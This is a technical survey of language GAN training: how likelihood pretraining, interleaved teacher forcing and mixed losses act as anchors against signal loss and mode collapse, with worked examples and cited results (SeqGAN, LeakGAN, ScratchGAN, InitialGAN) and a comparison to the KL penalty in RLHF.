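# Likelihood training as a safeguard in language GANs, and its relation to the KL penalty in RLHF

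## How language GANs are trained and how they break down

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two models that train against each other. The generator produces samples, and the discriminator learns to tell those samples from real data. A language GAN generates text this way. Researchers took up language GANs in the mid-2010s as an alternative to likelihood training, the ordinary method for text models, which raises the probability that the model gives to existing text. They had trouble getting adversarial training to work alone, and most language GANs also use likelihood training before or during adversarial training.

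Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the success of ChatGPT, appears to have a similar safeguard. RLHF also trains a text model on a score that a second model computes, and it adds a penalty on the text model's distance from an earlier copy of itself. In both cases, "anchor" here means any device that keeps a generator near a distribution learned by likelihood.

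### Likelihood training and the two directions of KL

Text models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An autoregressive model writes from left to right. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far, and draws one of them. The probability of a whole text x is then a product of the steps:

π(x) = π(x₁) · π(x₂ | x₁) · … · π(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

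Here π stands for the model, and p will stand for the distribution that real text comes from.

Maximum likelihood estimation (MLE) adjusts the model to give the texts in a dataset as high a probability as possible. Taking the logarithm of a text's probability turns a product over tokens into a sum with one term per token, so the model is trained to predict each token from the ones before it. In this method, called teacher forcing, the earlier tokens always come from the real text, even where the model would have written something else. If the dataset contains "the kettle began to whistle", the model practises predicting "whistle" after "the kettle began to", but it never practises continuing a worse beginning of its own.

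MLE also amounts to minimising a distance, or nearly a distance. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it gives different answers depending on which of the two comes first. The forward KL averages over the data:

KL(p || π) = Σₓ p(x) log [ p(x) / π(x) ]

The reverse KL averages over the model's own output:

KL(π || p) = Σₓ π(x) log [ π(x) / p(x) ]

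*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives the short proof that teacher forcing minimises the forward KL. The p(x) log p(x) part of the formula does not depend on the model, and the rest is the average negative log-likelihood.

A toy case shows what each direction punishes. Suppose that real text consists of two sentences, A and B, each half of the time. A model that only ever writes A has an infinite forward KL, since B keeps turning up in the data and the model gives it probability zero. Its reverse KL is a modest log 2, about 0.69. Now take a model that writes A and B 45% of the time each and gibberish in the remaining 10%. Its forward KL is only about 0.11, because both real sentences still get nearly their due, but its reverse KL is infinite. So the forward KL punishes omission and the reverse KL punishes invention. (Real models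 hardly ever assign a flat zero, so in practice the infinities become large numbers.)

The difference matters most when the model cannot fit the data properly. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) illustrates this by fitting a single bell curve to data with two humps. Minimizing the forward KL spreads the curve over both humps and the gap between them, while minimizing the reverse KL places it over only one hump.

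### Exposure bias

The forward KL does not evaluate text the model generates, which led to the worry that motivated adversarial training for text. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) gave the name exposure bias to the mismatch between training, where the model continues real text, and use, where it continues its own. If the model generates one odd word, it has to continue from text unlike anything in its training data. Its next guess is then likely to be worse, and the errors may accumulate.

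Researchers disagree about how badly these errors accumulate. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) treat teacher forcing as behaviour cloning, in which a learner copies an expert's choices in the situations the expert reached. This lets them apply a known bound: if the model's average error per token is ε when it continues real text, its total error over T tokens of free writing lies between Tε and T²ε. The total is near the lower bound if mistakes don't affect later tokens, and near the upper bound if each mistake spoils everything after it. They measured the growth on a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters, using a fine-tuned GPT-2 to stand in for the true distribution of text, and found it nearly quadratic. The error exceeded the lower bound by about 39% when the model sampled its tokens at random and 61% when it always took the most likely token.

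He et al. found a much smaller effect. They compared a model's continuations of real beginnings with its continuations of beginnings it had written itself. If exposure bias is serious, the real beginnings should help a lot, and longer ones should help more. They improved automatic scores by only about 1%, with no upward trend as the beginnings grew from 20 to 60 tokens. Human raters saw a gap of about 1% in quality and 3% in consistency. The model even recovered from beginnings with shuffled words, although replacing 30% of the tokens at random lowered its performance by around 10%.

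These findings may conflict less than they seem to. Arora and colleagues add up log-ratios, which have no upper limit, over texts of up to 512 tokens, so a few beginnings on which the model goes badly wrong can dominate the total. He and colleagues use bounded distances and word-overlap scores on much shorter stretches, where such cases have little effect. They also argue that the objective is not biased against good generation, because the forward KL reaches zero only when the model's output distribution matches the data exactly. Exposure bias can therefore only be a problem for imperfect models, though all real models are imperfect.

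The argument about exposure bias has continued since language GANs faded. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) still treats exposure bias as the mechanism by which errors compound in long outputs, and *DistillLens* (2026) uses a version of the excess-error measure to evaluate small models that learn from large ones. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the common calculation that a model with error rate e per token gets n tokens right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The formula is accurate only if errors are independent, which they are not in models that attend to their own earlier output.

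### The discriminator's score as a reward

Adversarial training removes the mismatch directly, because the generator learns from texts that it wrote itself. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set the training up as a game over one quantity:

V = Σₓ p(x) log D(x) + Σₓ π(x) log (1 − D(x))

D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to increase V, which means scoring real data near 1 and generated samples near 0, and adjusts the generator to decrease V. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator is D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + π(x)). Against that discriminator, the generator's loss is smallest when π equals p, and then D is ½ everywhere. The proof assumes that training can change π freely, but training a neural network changes its weights instead, and Goodfellow acknowledges in his tutorial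 that the guarantee does not carry over.

An image generator learns by following the gradient back through the discriminator, which shows how the score would change if a pixel were slightly brighter. This doesn't work for text because, as *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) points out, a slight change to a token usually doesn't produce another token. The gradient might show that a small change to "kettle" would make the text more realistic, but no word corresponds to that change. Sampling a token from a list of probabilities also has no usable derivative.

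Some researchers replace the draw with a smooth approximation, which makes the gradient less noisy but biased. The more common way out, and the one that leads to RLHF, is REINFORCE, an algorithm from reinforcement learning. It treats the generator as a policy: the text so far is the situation, the next token is the action, and the discriminator's score for the finished text is the reward R(x). The goal is a high average reward, Σₓ π(x) R(x). Since the gradient of π(x) equals π(x) times the gradient of log π(x), the gradient of the goal is

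Σₓ π(x) R(x) ∇ log π(x)

This is again an average over the model's own samples, so a program can estimate it. The program draws texts from the generator, scores them with the discriminator, and raises each text's log-probability in proportion to its score. This doesn't require the discriminator's derivative. Most implementations also subtract a baseline, such as the average reward of recent samples, which makes the estimate less noisy without changing the expected gradient.

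The REINFORCE update is closely related to MLE. Both raise the log-probabilities of texts, but MLE takes the texts from the dataset and weights them equally, while REINFORCE takes them from the generator and weights them by reward. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca et al., 2019) shows that the two are the same if the reward is p(x) / π(x), because the π(x) that weights the reward in the expectation then cancels. A perfect discriminator would provide that ratio as D(x) / (1 − D(x)). But real discriminators are classifiers trained on finite data, and the generator gets no reward for kinds of sentences it never samples.

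The reward also changes during training, because the discriminator keeps retraining on the generator's latest output. A text that scored well yesterday may score badly today, which is why the tutorial calls the generator's situation a strange kind of reinforcement learning. A text generator trained with REINFORCE has to learn from this score alone, without the discriminator's gradient that image generators use.

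### Signal loss and mode collapse

A text generator with random weights produces incoherent text. Ranzato and colleagues put a typical vocabulary at 10⁴ words or more and a typical sentence at 10 to 30 words, which makes at least 10⁴⁰ possible sentences, nearly all of them incoherent. The discriminator soon learns to reject the generator's samples and gives every one a score near zero.

Scores near zero contain almost no information. For example, suppose a generator can write only three sentences, a, b and c, and has one adjustable number for each. Each sentence starts with a probability of one third. The REINFORCE gradient on each number is the sentence's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward.

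| Rewards for a, b, c | Average reward | Push on a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.31 | 0.11 | −0.033, −0.033, +0.067 |

In the first row, the probabilities stay the same. In the second, c becomes more likely at the expense of the others. The update depends on the spread of the rewards, not their level, so three scores of 0.9 would also produce no change. When the discriminator confidently rejects every sample, it gives them all the same low score, and the reward no longer shows the generator how to improve. This breakdown is signal loss. Without a baseline, a small batch would still shift probability in the first row towards whichever sentences were sampled, but these shifts cancel out over many batches.

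Goodfellow and colleagues encountered the same problem with images in 2014. Because log (1 − D(x)) goes flat early in training, they had the generator maximise log D(x) instead, which keeps the gradient strong. This helps less with text. Under REINFORCE, the logarithm can enlarge the difference between scores of 0.0001 and 0.001, but it does so even if that difference is only noise in the discriminator, and it can't separate equal scores. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues addressed the problem by having the discriminator score the text after every token, since the first few words of a bad sentence can pass for real even when the whole sentence cannot.

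Mode collapse is a different failure, and it can occur even when the reward is perfectly informative. If the three sentences have fixed scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, the generator gets the highest average reward by writing sentence a every time. All three may be good sentences, and the difference of 0.1 may mean nothing, but the average reward includes no credit for variety. In a GAN, the discriminator is supposed to correct this. Once the generator writes only sentence a, the discriminator receives many fake copies of it and lowers its score. The generator may then move on to sentence b. The tutorial reproduces an experiment on toy data in which the generator cycles this way, covering one cluster of the data at a time and never all of them together.

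Goodfellow suspects that mode collapse comes from the training procedure. The generator and discriminator take their gradient steps simultaneously, which often has the same effect as training the generator against a fixed discriminator. The generator's best response is then to produce only whatever that discriminator scores highest. His tutorial argues against the alternative explanation that GANs collapse because they behave like the reverse KL and settle on one mode. GANs whose loss approximates the forward KL also collapse, and the reverse KL favours as many modes as the model has the capacity to cover, while GANs often cover fewer. His evidence comes from images and toy data, but language GANs have the same weakness. *Rethinking Exposure Bias In Language Modeling* (2019) lists a risk to diversity among the drawbacks of existing language GANs.

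An anchor might help against either breakdown, but the requirements may differ. It can help against signal loss only if it brings the generator close enough to real text that the discriminator scores some samples higher than others. To help against mode collapse, it has to maintain the probability of good sentences that the current reward does not favor.

### The same arrangement in RLHF

RLHF trains a language model to write text that people prefer, whereas a GAN trains it to write text that a discriminator can't tell from real text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic pipeline in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, usually by MLE on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then collect human judgements about which of several answers is better, and train a reward model to predict those judgements.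 In the last step, policy optimisation, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is at best a proxy for what people want, so training can lead to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. To limit this, developers add a KL penalty, which penalises the reverse KL from the policy (the model being trained) to a reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the supervised model. RLHF is now one of several training stages after pretraining, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

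Language GANs and RLHF both use a text generator, a learned score, a policy-gradient update, and something derived from likelihood training that keeps the generator from drifting. But MLE on real text reduces the forward KL to the data, while RLHF penalizes the reverse KL to another model. Do the likelihood-based safeguards in language GANs do the same job as the KL penalty?

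## Likelihood pretraining as a starting point

In most language GANs, developers first train the generator as an ordinary language model, by MLE on real text, and then train it against a discriminator. This first stage, likelihood pretraining, is the simplest of the safeguards, and it is still used as a warm-up stage in adversarial training of large language models. SeqGAN, one of the first text generators to learn from a discriminator's score through REINFORCE, is an example.

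### SeqGAN's procedure

Yu and colleagues train SeqGAN in five steps:

1. They give both networks random weights and train the generator by MLE until it stops improving.
2. The pretrained generator writes a set of sequences, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones.
3. The generator writes new sequences, receives the discriminator's scores and takes one or more REINFORCE steps.
4. The generator writes fresh fakes, as many as there are real examples, and the discriminator retrains on both.
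5. Steps 3 and 4 alternate until training converges.

The discriminator can score only finished sequences, so step 3 needs a way to reward single tokens. For each token, the generator completes the sequence several times from that point, and the average score of the completions becomes the token's reward. If completions of "the kettle began" average 0.4 and completions of "the kettle purple" average 0.05, "began" gets a higher reward than "purple". The number of generator steps per discriminator update also matters. When it was high, the generator improved quickly at first, but the discriminator fell behind and its scores became misleading.

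MLE alone took about 150 epochs (passes through the training data) to level off on the synthetic data that Yu and colleagues used. When they cut pretraining to 20 epochs in one experiment, adversarial training improved the generator slowly and unstably. They attribute this to a loss of training signal, because the generator was still writing almost at random. The completions used to score each token make this worse, since they come from the same poor generator and even a well-chosen token scores badly if gibberish follows it.

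Yu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training of sequence models needs sufficient pretraining. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because it compares short and long pretraining in only one system, on one synthetic dataset, with a discriminator that scores only whole sequences. With a different reward or a less noisy gradient, the generator might have succeeded even after short pretraining.

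### What the oracle score leaves out

The synthetic data came from a made-up language. Yu and colleagues took an LSTM (a recurrent network, then a standard design for text models), gave it random weights and treated its output as real text. This network, the oracle, produced 10,000 training sequences of 20 tokens each. It could also grade the generators, because it assigns a probability to any sequence. Each generator wrote 100,000 sequences, and its score was the average negative log-probability that the oracle gave them:

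score = −Σₓ π(x) log p(x)

Lower is better. Random tokens scored 10.310, the MLE generator 9.038 and SeqGAN 8.736.

The reverse KL equals the score minus the entropy of the generator, which measures how widely the generator spreads its probability. Without the entropy term, the score doesn't reward variety. Suppose real text consists of sentence A 60% of the time and sentence B 40% of the time. A generator that matches this distribution exactly scores 0.67, while one that only writes A gets a better (lower) score of 0.51.

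In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) exploited this gap by adjusting only the temperature, a setting that changes how a trained model draws its tokens. At temperature α, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/α and rescales the results to sum to one. For example, a temperature of 0.5 turns probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% into about 78%, 20% and 2%. The model then makes fewer odd choices, and its output is less varied. Caccia and colleagues lowered the temperature of an MLE model and compared its oracle score with the published scores of SeqGAN and three later language GANs.

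| Generator | Oracle score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| MLE, temperature 1.0 | 9.40 |
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL | 6.91 |
| MLE, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| MLE, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

The model with the best score writes practically the same sequence every time. Scores also vary between papers. The MLE baseline is 9.40 in this table and 9.038 in the SeqGAN experiments, a larger difference than SeqGAN's original lead over MLE.

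A fair comparison has to look at quality and diversity together. Caccia and colleagues did this with a temperature sweep, generating text from each model at many temperatures and plotting quality against diversity. A model whose curve lies below another's throughout is better whatever balance of the two a user wants. The MLE model's curve lay below those of the GANs trained with reinforcement learning everywhere, on both the synthetic data and news sentences. They measured quality on the news data with BLEU-5, which reflects how many runs of up to five words also occur in real text, and diversity with Self-BLEU-5, which reflects how many occur in the model's other sentences, so a higher Self-BLEU-5 means more repetition. At temperature 0.8, for instance, the MLE model had a BLEU-5 of 0.32 and a Self-BLEU-5 of 0.41, against 0.27 and 0.51 for LeakGAN.

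These overlap scores are weak evidence on their own. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues found that a simple five-word frequency model scored almost the same as real news on BLEU-5 (20.67 against 20.73 on a scale of 100), although its sentences were very poor. But Caccia and colleagues got the same ranking from two different measures. They measured quality by scoring the samples with a language model trained on real text. For the second measure, they trained a language model on the samples and used it to score real text, which gives poor results if the samples lack variety. In *Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models*, Tevet, Habib and colleagues (2018) approximated the probabilities behind GAN output so that they could apply ordinary language-model metrics. They similarly found that the GANs did substantially worse than the best language models of the time.

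SeqGAN has one result from human judges. Yu and colleagues mixed 20 real Chinese poems with 20 from SeqGAN and 20 from an MLE model, and asked 70 experts which ones a person had written. The experts judged 60% of the real poems, 54% of SeqGAN's and 42% of the MLE model's to be human-written. The gain in quality may well be real, but the test can't detect lost diversity either, because the judges rated poems one at a time. It also didn't include an MLE model at a lower temperature.

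### What keeps the generator near its starting point

Once pretraining ends, the MLE loss plays no further part in SeqGAN. Each later update depends on the generator's current weights, its samples and the discriminator's scores. The pretrained weights do not appear in the formula. Someone could delete the saved copy after the first adversarial step and training would continue exactly as before. Real text still has an influence, but only through the discriminator that learns from it. Pretraining therefore sets where adversarial training starts and exerts no pull afterwards. (Some language GANs also continue MLE updates during adversarial training, which is a different device.)

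The three-sentence generator from the discussion of mode collapse shows the consequence. Suppose pretraining has given sentences a, b and c a probability of one third each, and the discriminator's scores stay fixed at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, sentence a has a probability of about 34% after ten REINFORCE steps and 90% after roughly 1,100. The update rule is the same throughout, and nothing in it raises the probabilities of b and c again, so the generator keeps its variety early on only because it has hardly moved from its starting point.

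A short calculation makes this general. Call the pretrained weights θ₀, the weights after K adversarial steps θ_K, the learning rate η and the gradient at step k g_k. With plain gradient steps, the total movement cannot exceed the sum of the individual movements:

‖θ_K − θ₀‖ ≤ η (‖g₁‖ + … + ‖g_K‖)

A small learning rate and few steps keep the right-hand side small, so they act as an implicit anchor. For a simple bowl-shaped loss, stopping after K steps has nearly the same effect as penalizing the squared distance from θ₀ with strength about 1/(ηK). This equivalence holds only loosely for a GAN, because its reward shifts during training. The limit also applies to the weights, and a small change in weights can sometimes change the text a lot.

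Language GANs of the 2010s relied heavily on this implicit anchor. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues observe that developers limited the number of adversarial epochs and often used a small learning rate, and suspect that this is why the models barely improved on MLE. Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly had already warned in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (2018) that language GANs can be extremely sensitive to their random starting weights and to small changes in training settings, so reporting only the best run is misleading. According to Caccia and colleagues, that paper also suggested that the best GANs tend to stay close to the MLE solution.

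Caccia and colleagues found support for this in their own search. They built a GAN that could switch on or off the improvements proposed in several papers, including MLE pretraining, and ran 300 trials over the combinations. The best GANs had the smallest learning rate and a considerable amount of pretraining, but the plain MLE model still outperformed them with one sixth as many trials. If the most successful adversarial runs are the ones that change the pretrained model least, the adversarial updates probably did more harm than good. The search doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, though, because it also varied whether the GAN received MLE updates during adversarial training.

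They also found that as soon as adversarial training began, the generator's entropy fell sharply and its average negative log-probability on held-out text jumped. This average equals the forward KL plus a constant, so the generator had started to lose the fit to the data that MLE had given it. Pretraining had dealt with signal loss by making the discriminator's scores informative enough to move the generator, but it did not protect against mode collapse. Caccia and colleagues suggest that this explains the early enthusiasm for language GANs, because MLE produced a good model, adversarial training removed some of its entropy, and the result scored better on metrics that measured only quality.

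### Language GANs without pretraining

Several researchers have trained language GANs with no MLE stage for the generator, which shows that pretraining isn't strictly necessary, but they had to find other ways to make the discriminator's early scores useful.

Press, Bar and colleagues (2017), in *Language Generation with Recurrent Generative Adversarial Networks without Pre-training*, made the task easier at first. Their generator writes single characters, and it passes a weighted average of possible characters from one step to the next. The gradient can therefore flow back through the discriminator, without REINFORCE. Training this network directly on sequences of 32 characters produced strings of question marks and repeated letters. Press and colleagues then tried three changes:

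- a curriculum that starts with sequences of one character and slowly lengthens them
- sequences of every length up to the current maximum in each batch
- "teacher helping", in which the generator receives a real beginning and adds only the last character

With the curriculum, varied lengths and teacher helping combined, 87.7% of the generated words and 19.2% of the three-word sequences appeared in held-out text, compared with 28.8% and none for the network without them. The curriculum alone helped little: 79.9% of the words appeared in held-out text at a length of five characters, but only 59.7% did at ten and 27% at full length. Adding varied lengths raised the full-length figure to 68.1%, and teacher helping brought most of the remaining improvement.

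Teacher helping resembles teacher forcing because the generator continues real text and never its own mistakes. The loss comes from the discriminator instead of the likelihood, but real text supplies the context that a pretrained generator would otherwise have to write. Press and colleagues acknowledge that this may reintroduce exposure bias. Their model's best sentences still read like "Researchers have played people a". The experiment shows that a generator can learn something from scratch, but it does not show whether the result is competitive, because they did not compare their model with one trained by MLE.

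De Masson d'Autume and colleagues set a higher standard with ScratchGAN, which generates whole words and uses REINFORCE. They scored the text after every token and trained the generator on batches of 512 or 768 samples, because averaging over more samples reduces the noise in the gradient. They also regularised the discriminator to stop it memorising the training data, for instance by dropping some of its inputs at random and penalising large weights. A discriminator that memorises the data can reject every new sentence, which brings back signal loss.

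When de Masson d'Autume and colleagues added these elements one after another to a SeqGAN-like model, larger batches brought the biggest improvement, and regularisation also helped substantially. They judged the models by Fréchet Embedding Distance (FED), which converts real and generated sentences into vectors and compares the means and spreads of the two sets. The SeqGAN-like model without pretraining had an FED of 0.084, and ScratchGAN had 0.015. None of the 50 runs with different random seeds diverged or collapsed. Each run lasted at least 100,000 generator steps, so short training cannot explain this stability, although they kept the saved version with the best FED on validation data.

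The appendices describe some limits. The test of sensitivity to training settings included only batches of 512 and 768, so it showed stability only with large batches. On the news data, the best discount factor, which sets how much a token's reward counts for the tokens before it, was 0.23. A score three tokens later counts for about 1%, so the generator learned almost entirely from immediate feedback. When the discriminator wasn't given each word's position, the generator avoided both short and long sentences. A curriculum of increasingly complex discriminators failed, as did taking five discriminator steps for every generator step. On a small dataset, the discriminator quickly overfitted.

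ScratchGAN's results depend a good deal on the measure. It did slightly better than MLE on FED, while the language-model scores suggested that MLE samples were more diverse. The largest gap is in perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word of held-out text. On the news data, perplexity was 154 for ScratchGAN and 42 for MLE (lower is better, and random weights give 5,725), which means that ScratchGAN's forward KL to real text is about 1.3 nats higher per word. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues correctly point out that perplexity favours the model trained to minimise it, but the gap also indicates how much real text a generator can neglect while its samples look comparable to those of an MLE model. Samples from both models are still flawed at this scale. For example, one ScratchGAN sentence ends "our families are coming from a friend of a family".

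ScratchGAN also starts with some knowledge of language. Its word representations include GloVe vectors, which other researchers had computed from how often words occur together in a large corpus and which stay fixed during training. In *InitialGAN*, Ren and Li (2022) removed these vectors and found that ScratchGAN no longer outperformed MLE on news sentences. They also questioned FED, because replacing 10% of the words in a set of sentences with random ones hardly changed it. The same replacement lowered their own measure, which counts how many sentences in each of two sets have close matches in the other, from about 0.75 to below 0.5.

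Ren and Li's alternative, InitialGAN, uses neither pretrained vectors nor REINFORCE. Its generator produces a vector for each word, the discriminator evaluates the vectors, and the gradient passes directly from the discriminator to the generator. Parts of the generator's input are randomly masked, even after training, to make the output varied. Without this masking the output collapsed, and its Self-BLEU reached 71.88, about double the value for real image captions. Ren and Li also added normalisation to the LSTM to keep the gradient from shrinking as it passed through the layers.

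InitialGAN initializes all its weights randomly, but it still uses likelihood training. Before the adversarial stage, a third network called the aligner learns to turn words into vectors and back. It trains on real text by predicting masked words, and its loss includes the negative log-probability of the correct word. Ren and Li then freeze the aligner, and the generator uses the aligner's final layer to turn vectors into words. The rest of the generator never receives an MLE update, but it works in a vector space shaped by likelihood training.

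InitialGAN outperformed MLE on Inverse BLEU, which measures how well the generated sentences cover real ones, by 33.06 to 32.03 on image captions and 17.74 to 16.97 on news. Ren and Li believe it is the first language GAN to do so without pretraining. However, the comparison omits the temperature sweep because InitialGAN has no word probabilities to adjust. On news, the MLE samples were more varied than real sentences (Self-BLEU of 17.21 against 20.47, where lower means more varied), while InitialGAN's were less varied (23.74). Lowering the MLE model's temperature a little would trade some variety for quality, and might close the Inverse BLEU gap on news, which is less than one point.

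### Whether MLE already does the discriminator's work

The experiments so far suggest that adversarial training adds little to a well-trained language model. Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022), in *Are GANs overkill for NLP?*, offer a theoretical reason: under certain conditions, MLE already optimizes the same objective as adversarial training, and does so more efficiently.

They describe a discriminator as a function f that gives each text a value between 0 and 1, with high values for suspected fakes. Its advantage is the difference between its average on generated text and its average on real text:

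advantage(f) = Σₓ π(x) f(x) − Σₓ p(x) f(x)

An advantage of 0 means f does no better than guessing. A generator is hard to distinguish if no available f has a large advantage.

This goal can differ from maximum likelihood. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give the example of modelling people's ages with a uniform distribution from 0 to some maximum m. Maximum likelihood sets m to the age of the oldest person alive, 119 when they wrote, because any lower value would give that person a probability of zero. But this model puts about 17% of people above 100, so a discriminator would easily spot its samples as fake. A smaller m would produce more convincing samples. They attribute the problem to the poor choice of model, since no uniform distribution resembles the real distribution of ages.

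For a richer family of models, the two goals coincide. Take a log-linear model, which gives each text a probability proportional to exp(θ₁f₁(x) + θ₂f₂(x) + …), where each feature fᵢ measures some property of the text and each θᵢ is an adjustable weight. The derivative of the forward KL with respect to θᵢ is

∂KL(p || π) / ∂θᵢ = Σₓ π(x) fᵢ(x) − Σₓ p(x) fᵢ(x)

which is exactly the advantage of fᵢ as a discriminator. If one feature is the frequency of "the", and the model writes "the" too rarely, a discriminator could use that fact to catch it. MLE corrects the same error by raising the weight of that feature. At the MLE solution every derivative is zero, so none of the features can tell real text from generated text. A GAN restricted to this family would arrive at the same solution, if it converged.

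The general version doesn't need fixed features. Suppose a discriminator f has an advantage of at least a on the training data. Multiplying each text's probability by exp(−a·f(x)) and rescaling gives a new model whose average negative log-likelihood is lower by at least a²/2. For example, a discriminator that guesses correctly 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.2, so the new model improves by at least 0.02 per text. Conversely, if another model has a better likelihood and its probabilities differ from the first model's by no more than a constant factor, comparing the two yields a working discriminator. Using SeqGAN's code, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues confirmed that reweighting the generator with the trained discriminator improved its likelihood by at least the predicted amount.

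On this account, pretraining already brings the generator close to the adversarial goal, leaving the discriminator only the flaws that MLE didn't remove. But the argument assumes that the generator and the discriminator have similar power. If the discriminator can recognise a flaw that no generator in the family can avoid, the equivalence fails, as in the example of the ages. In practice the remedy would be a larger generator, which Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest training by MLE from the beginning. They don't claim that MLE is better in general, and they note that a higher likelihood doesn't always mean that samples look better to people.

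The efficient form of the argument also assumes that the discriminator works one token at a time, because rescaling the probabilities of all possible texts is usually infeasible. The discriminator is given the beginning of a real text, followed by either the real next token or the model's choice, and classifies that token as real or generated. The model never has to continue its own writing, so the discriminator would not detect the errors that exposure bias causes to build up over a long passage. Those errors were the original reason for adversarial training.

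## Interleaved teacher forcing and mixed losses

Pretraining no longer constrains the generator once adversarial training begins, so several researchers kept training it on real text while it learned from the discriminator. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) did this in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* because pretraining alone was not enough. They wanted a chatbot whose replies a discriminator could not tell from human ones. They first trained their generator by MLE on film subtitles and then switched to REINFORCE, but its perplexity soared after a few hours of adversarial training.

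### Human replies as a remedy for signal loss

Li and colleagues attribute the breakdown to a loss of training signal. The generator is exposed to human replies only indirectly, through the discriminator's scores of its own replies. If a few unlucky batches make its writing worse, the discriminator soon identifies all its replies as machine-generated, and the generator has almost no chance of finding a good reply by random sampling.

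This explanation is plausible, but the sharp rise in perplexity doesn't prove it. Perplexity also rises in mode collapse, because the model then gives almost no probability to most human replies. Li and colleagues infer the cause from how the training works and don't show the discriminator's scores during the breakdown.

Their remedy adds one step to each round of training:

1. The discriminator takes five steps, learning each time from a human reply and a generated one.
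2. The generator replies to a real conversation, receives a score and takes one REINFORCE step.
3. The generator takes one teacher-forcing step on the human reply to the same conversation.

Li and colleagues arrived at the third step by way of the reward. REINFORCE moves the weights along R(y) ∇ log π(y | x), where x is the conversation so far and y is the reply. They proposed treating the human reply as if the generator had written it, with a reward of 1. The update is then simply ∇ log π(y | x), which is the MLE gradient for that reply. (With a baseline b, the weight is 1 − b, which amounts to MLE with a smaller step.)

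They also proposed a variant in which the discriminator scores the human reply like any other. The generator learns from the reply only if the score exceeds the baseline, and the score sets the size of the update. If the baseline is 0.4, a human reply that scores 0.9 gets nearly full weight, while a human "I don't know" that scores 0.2 is ignored, perhaps because the generator writes it so often that the discriminator classifies it as machine text. The variant therefore trains the generator towards a filtered version of the data. When the discriminator correctly identifies every generated reply, it scores human ones near 1 and the baseline falls towards 0, so the update becomes almost pure MLE just when the reward has stopped being useful.

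Li and colleagues describe the teacher-forcing step as a regulariser that constrains the generator once it starts to deviate from the training data. This description fits the behaviour of the MLE gradient, whose average is zero when the model matches the data and generally grows as the two move apart.

In Li and colleagues' human evaluation, judges preferred the adversarial model's reply to that of a strong MLE-based system in 62% of single exchanges, and preferred the MLE-based system's reply in 18%. For three-turn conversations, the figures were 72% and 10%. These results support adversarial training and teacher forcing combined. The evidence for teacher forcing alone is the observation that training broke down without it. Li and colleagues saw no clear benefit when they tried the same method on machine translation, and they suspect it helps most where many different replies are acceptable.

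### LeakGAN, translation and visual dialogue

LeakGAN uses much less likelihood training. Its discriminator passes its internal features to the generator at every word, which gives the generator more information than a single score at the end. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Long Text Generation via Adversarial Training with Leaked Information*, pretrained the generator and then inserted one epoch of MLE after every 15 epochs of adversarial training. They argue that this gets the generator out of bad local minima and reduces mode collapse, and that it keeps the generator from moving too far from the MLE solution.

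LeakGAN has a separate defence against signal loss. Within each batch, it replaces the discriminator's scores with values that depend only on their rank, so a batch of tiny scores still produces a strong update, though the ranking also amplifies differences that are only noise. The MLE epochs are therefore needed mainly to prevent mode collapse, and they don't seem to have worked well. In the comparison on news text that Caccia and colleagues compiled, LeakGAN's Self-BLEU-5 was 0.51, about twice that of real sentences (0.24), while SeqGAN, which has no MLE epochs, was at 0.27.

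The difference may come from LeakGAN's handling of temperature, which Guo and colleagues raised during training and lowered for generation. The lower temperature reduces variety directly. Raising it in training may reduce variety further, because the model can adapt to it. Caccia and colleagues trained 30 GANs that differed only in training temperature, and those trained at higher temperatures produced less varied text. Interleaving one epoch in 16 was evidently not enough to prevent LeakGAN's repetitiveness, but this doesn't show that interleaving is useless.

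Machine translation researchers mixed the two kinds of training more evenly. *Improving Neural Machine Translation with Conditional Sequence Generative Adversarial Nets* (Yang, Chen et al., 2017) found that policy-gradient updates alone made training unstable, and followed each one with a teacher-forcing update. *Adversarial Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Xia et al., 2017) used MLE on a random half of its batches and adversarial training on the other half, and reported that this made training much more stable.

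Wu and colleagues suggest that the MLE batches smooth the generator's updates, which are very noisy because they estimate each REINFORCE gradient from a single sampled translation. This is a weaker claim than Li and colleagues' signal loss explanation, because noise can disrupt training even while the discriminator's scores remain informative. Even with half of the batches MLE, the generator became unstable at an initial learning rate of 0.2, whereas at 0.02 it improved quickly and steadily.

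On English-to-French translation, the adversarial model scored 31.91 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human reference. The same architecture trained by MLE scored 29.97, and a method that optimises BLEU more directly scored 31.3. Human judges preferred the adversarial model's translations to those of the BLEU-optimising method 59.4% of the time. But Wu and colleagues don't report scores for adversarial training without the MLE batches, so we don't know how much of the gain came from those batches.

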